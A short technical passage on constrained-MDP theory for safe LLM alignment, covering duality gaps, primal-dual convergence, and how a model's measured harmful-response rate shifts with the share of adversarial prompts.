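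Much of the CMDP theory still applies. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, proves that the duality gap depends mainly on how well the network can represent the necessary policies. Like the earlier results, the proof assumes that some setting of the network strictly satisfies the constraints. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the swings by proving that the latest policy converges. Its objective penalizes moving away from a reference model. Like the entropy bonus on the machine, this penalty makes the best policy unique for each multiplier.

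The guarantees for long-run averages, including the regret and violation bounds for continuing tasks, do not apply to the model that Dai and colleagues trained. They used conversations with a single response, so each episode ends after one exchange and the average cost is an average over prompts. There is no mixing time to estimate and no starting state whose influence must fade. The average also depends on which prompts users send. Suppose half of all attempts to provoke a harmful response succeed, and other prompts never cause harm. If 1% of test prompts are such attempts, 0.5% of the model's responses are harmful. If attackers later send half of all prompts, that figure rises to 25%, although the model has not changed.
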